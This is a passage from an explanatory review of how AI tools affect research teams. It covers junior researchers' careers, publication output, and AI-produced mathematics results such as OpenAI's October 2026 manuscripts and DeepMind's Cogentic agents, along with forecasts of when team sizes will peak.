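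Filimonovic and colleagues present a more favourable picture. Researchers they classified as AI users published in journals with an average prestige score about 1% higher than matched researchers did, and their extra papers included some in the top 5% of journals. Their best paper of the year appeared in a journal with a 5% higher score, and their worst in one with a 3% lower score. Publishing more papers tends to widen the gap between a researcher's best and worst by chance. With the number of papers held constant, the best paper's journal still scored 2.8% higher, but the decline for the worst paper was no longer significant. However, if the classification favours people who were having a productive few years anyway, they might also have placed their papers well without AI.

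The additional papers can also overlap in subject. Hao and colleagues used SPECTER2, the program that Matsui applied to solo papers, to measure the range of subjects in samples of 1,000 papers. AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range than others. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite each other, which suggests that people were working on similar problems without building on each other's results. Some repetition is useful because it catches errors, but if ten groups train similar networks on the same public scans, their ten papers are worth less than ten papers on different questions.

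### Specialists and cheap tools

Whether a tool replaces a specialist depends on what the specialist knows. The Kinect, a cheap motion-sensing camera that Microsoft released in 2010, is a good example from before the current AI tools. It let people play video games by moving their bodies. Hackers soon got it to work with ordinary computers, and researchers could then track movement at a fraction of the earlier cost.

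Teodoridis used this event in *Understanding Team Knowledge Production* to study which experts teams needed. Cheap motion sensing substituted for the motion-sensing specialists whom teams would previously have included, and made it easier to involve specialists from other areas. For example, a group studying how patients recover from a stroke might once have needed an engineer to build a tracking system. With a Kinect, the group could do without the engineer, and a physiotherapist's knowledge of movement would become more useful.

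*Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories* (Furman and Teodoridis, 2020) uses the same event to study how automating research tasks changes what people work on. Furman and Teodoridis stress that the Kinect's arrival in research was unanticipated. Nobody could have chosen a team or a topic in preparation for it, which gives the Kinect an advantage over most of the AI evidence. It removes some of the selection that affects comparisons of AI users with other people, though researchers still chose whether to use the device.

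"Specialists" is too broad a category for describing AI's effect on demand. In the lab of six, the program that outlines cells lowers the value of that skill, but it may raise the value of a pathologist who can say which of the newly measured differences matter in a disease. Teams using the earlier machine learning studied by Bianchini and colleagues seemed to add a computer scientist because someone had to run it. The Kinect did not need one, and a chatbot is more like the Kinect in this respect. One device in one area of research can't show how general the pattern is, especially since a language model can also supply some of the physiotherapist's knowledge.

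Automation doesn't always free researchers from routine work. Barbara Ribeiro and colleagues studied synthetic biology laboratories, where researchers use robots and digital tools to design and build biological systems. They found that "mundane" work persisted and new kinds emerged, according to the University of Manchester's *How are everyday scientific practices influenced by automation and digitalization?* Their paper's title describes this work as "amplified and diversified". When a robot handles a thousand samples, someone still has to label them, check the files and notice when a run has failed. Such tasks often go to the most junior person available, so automation may change what junior researchers do instead of removing their jobs.

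### How quickly juniors come to lead

Hao and colleagues define junior scientists as those who have never been last author on a paper. Among 2.3 million people who started as juniors, they found that AI users had a 45% chance of becoming project leaders, 13.64% higher than for the others. In two of the six sciences, the difference was not statistically significant even by a loose standard. AI users were also less likely to leave academia, though this difference was smaller for women and much smaller for researchers in Africa and South America.

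The figure that has attracted most attention is the time a junior takes to lead a project, which was 7.33 years for AI users and 8.70 for others. Hao and colleagues assume that each junior has a constant rate, λ, of becoming a leader, and fit λ to the careers they observe. The expected time is then

1/λ + 1

where the extra year reflects their exclusion of careers that lasted only one year. The two estimates imply rates of about 0.158 and 0.130 a year, so AI users became leaders about 22% faster.

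This difference could arise even if AI had no effect on anyone's career. The sample leaves out juniors who were still publishing after 2022 without having led a project, because their outcome was not yet known. Someone in the sample who started in 2016 and became a leader must therefore have done so within about nine years, whereas someone who started in 1985 could have taken thirty. Most AI users started recently, because few scientists used AI earlier, so their average time to become a leader would be shorter. Comparing people who started in the same year would remove this problem.

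Smaller teams could also speed up promotion to project leader, defined here as last author, because each paper has only one last author. AI papers average 5.57 authors, so about 18% of the names on them are in last place, compared with 14% on other papers, which average 6.90. An author on an AI paper is therefore about 24% more likely to be its leader. A leader by this definition may not have a permanent post and can be on a one-year contract.

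The career results apply to machine learning and deep learning. Hao and colleagues could not extend them to the period since ChatGPT because too little time has passed to observe whole careers.

To study language models, Zhang and colleagues measured authors' academic age, the number of years since their first publication. Among matched papers in the PLoS journals, it averaged 17.2 years for papers with more AI-like text and 17.8 for the others. In the Nature Portfolio, the averages were 20.9 and 21.5. The PLoS papers with more AI-like text had younger first, middle and last authors, which suggests that younger groups use chatbots more, rather than that AI has replaced the older members of existing groups. In the Nature Portfolio, the share of junior authors was about the same, and the difference arose because papers with more AI-like text had fewer late-career authors and more mid-career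 ones.

Teams can become younger on average even if, as Hao and colleagues found, AI papers have fewer junior authors. A technician who has published for thirty years without ever being last author is junior by their definition but old by Zhang and colleagues'. Suppose a team's six members have published for 2, 5, 10, 20, 25 and 30 years, an average of 15.3. If the one with thirty years is a technician whose work AI takes over, the team loses a junior member and its average academic age falls to 12.4. However, Yu found that lead authors in structural biology became more experienced after AlphaFold, so the effect may also differ between tools and fields.

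### Fewer posts and faster promotion

Juniors who have a post can be promoted faster even as the number of junior posts falls. For example, if a field has 100 labs, each with a leader and four juniors, and juniors replace the twelve leaders who retire every year, each junior has a 3% chance of promotion in a given year. If AI lets every lab manage with three juniors, 100 junior posts disappear and the chance of promotion for the remaining 300 juniors rises to 4%.

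A study of publication records would detect the faster promotion but miss much of the loss. Hao and colleagues count a career from its first paper, so a student whom no lab admitted never enters their data. Filimonovic and colleagues found the largest gains in output among people in the first seven years of their careers, but they included only authors who published both before and after ChatGPT's release. A postdoc who left research in 2022 because there was no job is in neither the AI-assisted group nor its comparison group.

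None of these studies has records of posts and pay for research assistants, doctoral students and postdocs, which are needed to tell how AI affects demand for them. The closest evidence comes from the grant proposals that Hosseinioun and colleagues examined. Those involving AI budgeted more money for people, but a larger salary budget could pay for an experienced engineer instead of two students.

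Contaldi cites two figures that are suggestive at most. In the jobs most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 has dropped 16% relative to older colleagues, but most of those jobs are not in research. Doctoral admissions at major American research universities fell by 15% for autumn 2026. The main explanation is cuts to federal research funding, and no one has examined whether AI contributed. If funding recovers and admissions do not, AI would become a more plausible cause, though universities might also be slow to rebuild programmes they had cut.

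### Learning judgment by doing the work

Junior researchers have traditionally learned to run projects by working on other people's. Using contribution statements, Hao and colleagues found that juniors at first mostly run experiments and analyse data. Conceptual work, such as conceiving ideas and writing papers, then makes up a growing share of their contributions, reaching 60% or more when they lead a project themselves.

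AI could remove the early part of this sequence. The image analyst in the lab of six may have learned which images to distrust by outlining thousands of cells. A student who has only seen the program's outlines could find it harder to notice when they are wrong. Contaldi worries that established researchers may now finish alone what they would once have done with students and postdocs, but could not test this because arXiv's records do not include career stage.

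Losing routine work could also improve training. A student who does not have to outline cells for a year could spend it designing experiments and finding out why they fail, which might teach judgment sooner. The effect probably depends on the task, since checking a calculation by hand teaches a student more than renaming a thousand files. No study of research teams has yet compared the judgment of people trained with AI to that of people trained without it.

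A lab leader spends time teaching a new student, and the student's routine work helps make up for that time. If a program does that work for less money, the leader still has to teach but gets less in return, and another lab may employ the student afterwards. Each leader could sensibly take fewer students even though the field needs them. Fellowships that pay students directly would reduce the lab's costs but not the hours of supervision.

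Doctoral students already use AI for some of their writing. Contaldi cites research on American dissertations in science and engineering that found AI-generated text in 1.7% of abstracts in 2023 and 29% in the first five months of 2026. Graduates with such abstracts were less likely to stay in academia. This is weak evidence that using AI harmed their training, because a student who already has a job in industry has less reason to work hard on a dissertation abstract.

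Any loss would take years to become visible. Hao and colleagues estimate that researchers first lead a project seven to nine years after their first paper, so if labs turned students away in 2026, there would be fewer new project leaders in the mid-2030s. Agrawal and colleagues expect judgment to remain hard for AI for about ten years, so the shortage would begin while science still depended on people for judgment.

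## Research carried out largely by AI, and what it implies for team size

In 2026, AI systems began to do nearly all the execution in some research projects. Most of these were in mathematics, where research needs no laboratory and a computer can check the result. Author counts are a poor measure of team size here because some of the papers name no author, so counting the people means looking at who did what.

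### Hundreds of results from one model

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 problems in mathematics and related subjects. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly 9% of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on.

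Most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent (2026) in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive service. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that cost at $100 to $1,000, not counting failed attempts. If each of the 4,000 attempts cost as much as a success, the cost per problem with a result would be about eleven times higher, which is still at most a few months of a postdoc's pay.

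The number of people involved is unknown. Somebody assembled 4,000 problems and wrote the prompts, and a group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study advised OpenAI on the release, but the only name on its announcement is the company's. People had done more of the work on an earlier batch of ten results in August. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model found the arguments, people wrote them up with its help, and the model then translated each proof into code that a computer can check.

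The October release created a lot of work for mathematicians outside the company. About 42% of the papers came with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The check ensures that the proof establishes the statement in the code, but an expert still has to confirm that this statement matches the theorem in the paper. Johan Commelin, who directs a project that maintains a library of Lean proofs, told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that some of the code seemed to prove weaker statements than the papers did. Chaim Goodman-Strauss of the Museum of Mathematics found new ideas in a paper on three-dimensional tiles but thought it was needlessly hard to read.

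If a specialist took a month to understand each of the 372 results, the reading would take 31 person-years. The month is only a guess, but even a day per result would take more than a year. Finding the results took about 1,100 hours of computing, not counting the failures. The proofs complement human labour by making people who can read them more valuable, but those readers are not on the team that produced the proofs, and OpenAI does not employ them. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops and conferences on understanding major results from AI, which would pay for some of the reading.

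### One mathematician and a team of agents

On 2 December 2026 Google DeepMind posted two papers, 261 pages in all, that AI agents had produced with one outside mathematician. The longer one proves a case of a conjecture that Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra made in 1984. A whole number splits into primes in only one way, but this rule fails in some larger number systems, and the class group measures how badly it fails. Cohen and Lenstra predicted the average size of certain parts of these groups. The agents proved that for one family of number systems the average size of the part linked to the prime 5 is exactly 2, as predicted. Mathematicians had settled the same question for the prime 3 in 1971 and had been stuck since.

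The agents belong to Cogentic, a system that runs on an unreleased version of Google's Gemini 4 model and is described in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026). A coordinating agent splits the problem into several directions, and separate agents try to prove each one. Some reviewing agents then check every draft line by line, while others compare the drafts from a round to find shared mistakes. All the reviewers assume that each step is wrong until it is proved. If a draft fails, its sound parts and dead ends go into a permanent record. The coordinator isn't allowed any mathematical opinions, so it only manages the work.

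The one mathematician involved was Carlo Pagano of Concordia University, a visiting researcher at DeepMind. He took his doctorate under Lenstra, according to Faisal's *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* (2026). Accounts of his role differ in emphasis. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) describes the agents as working under his guidance. In 凤凰网's account, which is taken from the paper itself, Cogentic first improved a bound that had stood since 2000 and then showed that the average was finite. The researchers pushed it to look for the exact value, and only after it had found the value did Pagano understand enough of the proof to see the idea behind it.

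Pagano turned that idea into a method for any odd prime and gave it back to the agents, which used it to find a new proof of the 1971 theorem and the main result of the second paper. Another DeepMind agent, Aletheia 2, used the method to improve a bound for the prime 7.

The agents had the idea, and the person understood it well enough to make it useful elsewhere. This is close to the opposite of the division of labour in Fourie's model, where the leader supplies the judgment and everyone else carries it out. The case is a scale effect with a team of one, because it displaced nobody in any obvious way. Number theorists had regarded the problem as almost out of reach, and no team was about to solve it.

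Some projects involve even less human work. *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Cogentic produced six papers on 25 November with no human involvement beyond the initial prompt. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) mentions a 16-year-old high school student who has solved problems in combinatorics with an AI pipeline run from a laptop. Jones's account of the burden of knowledge implies that a newcomer would need either years of study or colleagues who have done it.

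### How far people guided the work

The best-known case outside mathematics comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In September 2026 it said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted to edit genes. In CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, calls it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He doesn't allege deliberate copying, and thinks it more likely that people steered the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told the *New York Times* that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists cannot see them.

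The dispute affects the count of people involved in the research. A biologist who told the agents which part of the databases to search would have made perhaps the most important decision in the project, though it may have taken only a few minutes. As of early October, nobody knew what the new system does. Finding out will probably require people to run laboratory experiments.

These counts also don't include the people who built the tools. If a hundred engineers spend a year on a system that produces a thousand results, each result has used a tenth of a person-year of their time. If the system produces only ten results, each has used ten person-years, more than most mathematics papers take. AI companies also chose to announce all of these cases, so they show what agents can do but are a poor guide to what the average researcher does with them.

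### How many researchers use agents

Fourie cites a survey by Lyttelton, Massenkoff and Wilmers of 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026. One in five regularly used coding agents, which write and run programs for their users. Use had surged only in late December 2025. Anthropic, which sells such an agent, published the survey. The share across science was probably lower, because social scientists who analyse data are more likely than most researchers to have a use for coding agents.

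Jin and colleagues have newer figures on AI use in general. They found that the share of new mathematics papers on arXiv that disclosed some use of AI grew about fivefold between March and August 2026. This can't be compared directly with the survey, because it counts papers and some authors surely don't disclose their use. But it suggests that any figure from early 2026 is already out of date.

### Team sizes before agents spread

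Fourie looked for an effect of AI on team size before this surge. The model described earlier predicts that while AI does only a small share of the work, teams should grow faster in fields where less of the work needs people. To test this, Fourie scored 3,600 abstracts from thirty fields, all published before ChatGPT. Theory, simulation and work with existing data scored zero; bench, field and clinical work scored one; and a mixture scored a half. Algebra and theoretical computer science averaged zero, and organic chemistry averaged more than 0.9.

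The main test follows 2,279 principal investigators, the people who lead research groups, through 36,186 preprints on thirteen servers. Fourie used each investigator's abstracts from before 2020 to score how physical their work was, then tested whether author lists changed differently for those with more physical work as AI improved. A negative estimate would fit the model. Through December 2025 the estimate was +0.19 with a standard error of 0.26, which is the wrong sign and well within the range of chance. The number of papers per investigator and the total number of authorships also showed no response. A provisional extension to June 2026 found no response either.

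Fourie interprets this as the situation before agents spread. If researchers had handed over almost none of their tasks, the model predicts almost no change. Teams also form long before their preprints appear, so Fourie expects the first visible response in the second half of 2026 at the earliest.

That reading is reasonable, but the result would look the same if the model were wrong. The reading also requires chatbots to have automated very little, although most researchers surveyed used them, and studies of solo papers and contribution statements found small changes from 2022 onwards. The test is also not very sensitive, as its margin of error runs from about −0.3 to +0.7, which leaves room for a modest effect in either direction.

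### Which teams should shrink first

Over the next few years, teams are predicted to stop growing first in the fields with the least work that only people can do. Under Fourie's central assumptions, there are seven such fields: algebra, theoretical computer science, geometry, statistics, computer science applications, statistical physics and, more surprisingly, political science. The eighth field narrowly missed the list, scoring 0.075 against a cutoff of 0.074, so the forecast that gives a date covers only the two fields that scored zero.

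To put a date on the peak, Fourie needed a measure of how fast AI is improving and took it from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half of the time. Fourie converts the horizon into the share of tasks that AI can do:

coverage = horizon ÷ (horizon + typical task length)

If the typical research task takes as long as the horizon, AI can do half of the tasks. Fourie then ran the model 20,000 times with different assumptions, including typical task lengths from two to 24 hours. If researchers adopt each improvement at once, the median date of the peak is early 2027, and 90% of runs fall between mid-2026 and early 2028. If adoption and publication take another six months to two years, the median moves to mid-2028.

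METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) gives newer figures, with horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. In the version of the model worked through earlier, teams are largest when AI does 92.6% of the tasks. The last column of the table assumes that the horizon keeps doubling at the same pace.

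| Typical research task | Coverage at a 27-hour horizon | Horizon needed for 92.6% | When models reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 93% | 25 hours | Already reached |
| 7 hours (the middle of Fourie's range) | 79% | 87 hours | About May 2027 |
| 24 hours | 53% | 300 hours | About December 2027 |

The forecast has held up well for AI's abilities. Public models may already be past the threshold in a field made up of two-hour tasks, and at the middle of the range they should pass it within a few months of Fourie's median date. Nobody has measured the length of a typical research task, which matters more than anything METR measures.

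### Why the date could be wrong

METR's tasks are largely software tasks, and the 27-hour figure comes from tasks with answers that can be checked. A program can be run and tested, but an argument about why a cell died, or a choice between two ways of measuring poverty, cannot, so an agent with a 27-hour horizon in software may be much less useful for such work. With a success rate of one half, someone also has to check which results are right. When checking takes nearly as long as doing the task, a lab saves little labour by giving the task to an agent, but the formula still counts it as covered.

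Results in mathematics suggest that the measure can also mislead in the other direction. OpenAI's model used about three hours of computing to solve problems that had been open for years, but it made no reported progress on nine in ten of the problems it tried. The time a problem takes people is not a very good guide to how hard it is for AI. Fourie acknowledges that test scores can misstate a tool's value when real work involves a different mix of tasks, and treats the dates as the part of the forecast that needs the most assumptions.

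Slow adoption could prevent the peak in team size, because it typically comes only when AI actually does about 91% of the tasks. When Fourie let long-run adoption settle anywhere between 80% and 100%, teams peaked in only half of the runs. Fourie concludes that there would be no peak if long-run adoption stayed below 80%, which is slightly too strong. The paper's range for the threshold starts at 75%, with a twentieth of the runs below that, so a few fields could still peak.

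Fourie sets out in advance what would count against the forecast. The forecast fails if tests of AI and surveys of its use show that AI does enough of the work in algebra and theoretical computer science to pass the threshold, but author counts in those fields have not peaked by the end of 2029. A peak in a laboratory science before the codifiable fields peaked would count against the predicted order, and a second turning point in any field would contradict the prediction of a single peak.

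Economic models rarely come with a test like this, and it is welcome. But if the test failed, we would not know whether the fault lay in the model, the conversion from software tasks to research tasks, the scores for each field or the use of author counts to stand for employment. The author counts are the weakest of these, because in the model a lab can employ more people by running more projects without adding a name to any paper. A peak would also be hard to detect in mathematics, where arXiv papers average only about two authors, so a complete shift from teams to working alone would remove only about one name per paper.

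Contaldi measured a fall in that average over the past year, which could be the start of the decline that Fourie predicts, a little ahead of the median date. But the number of people publishing in mathematics grew strongly over the same year, so the field does not appear to be losing researchers.

### When papers become cheap

Theoretical computer science is one of the two fields in the dated forecast, and one of its leading conferences, STOC, has already had to change its rules. The two previous meetings drew about 800 submissions each, while the public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November 2026. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, the programme committee says AI has made it much easier to write a paper on an important problem without understanding it. Each author may now submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and each needs a video of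 an author explaining the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

The rules are meant to ration reviewers' time and ensure that at least one person understands each paper, but they could also affect team size. If a paper counts towards the limit of everyone who signs it, two people can submit ten papers if they work separately but only five if they write everything together. This gives the most productive authors a reason to leave off marginal co-authors. The video requirement also slightly favours smaller teams, because only one person needs to understand the paper. Fourie's forecast is about theoretical computer science in 2027, and the rules might reduce author counts in that field that year even if AI had replaced nobody.

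Mathematicians have responded less uniformly. Quanta Magazine reports that the Association for Human Mathematics, which has more than 800 members, called for a boycott of OpenAI after the October release. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks Paul Erdős's open problems, announced changes meant to draw attention to why results are true rather than to how many problems have been solved. OpenAI had begun working with its advisory group in September, after the speed of the model's progress surprised even the company's own mathematicians, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. None of these measures reduces the amount of reading to be done. Someone has to do it, paid or unpaid, and universities have so far hired and promoted mathematicians mainly for proving theorems themselves.
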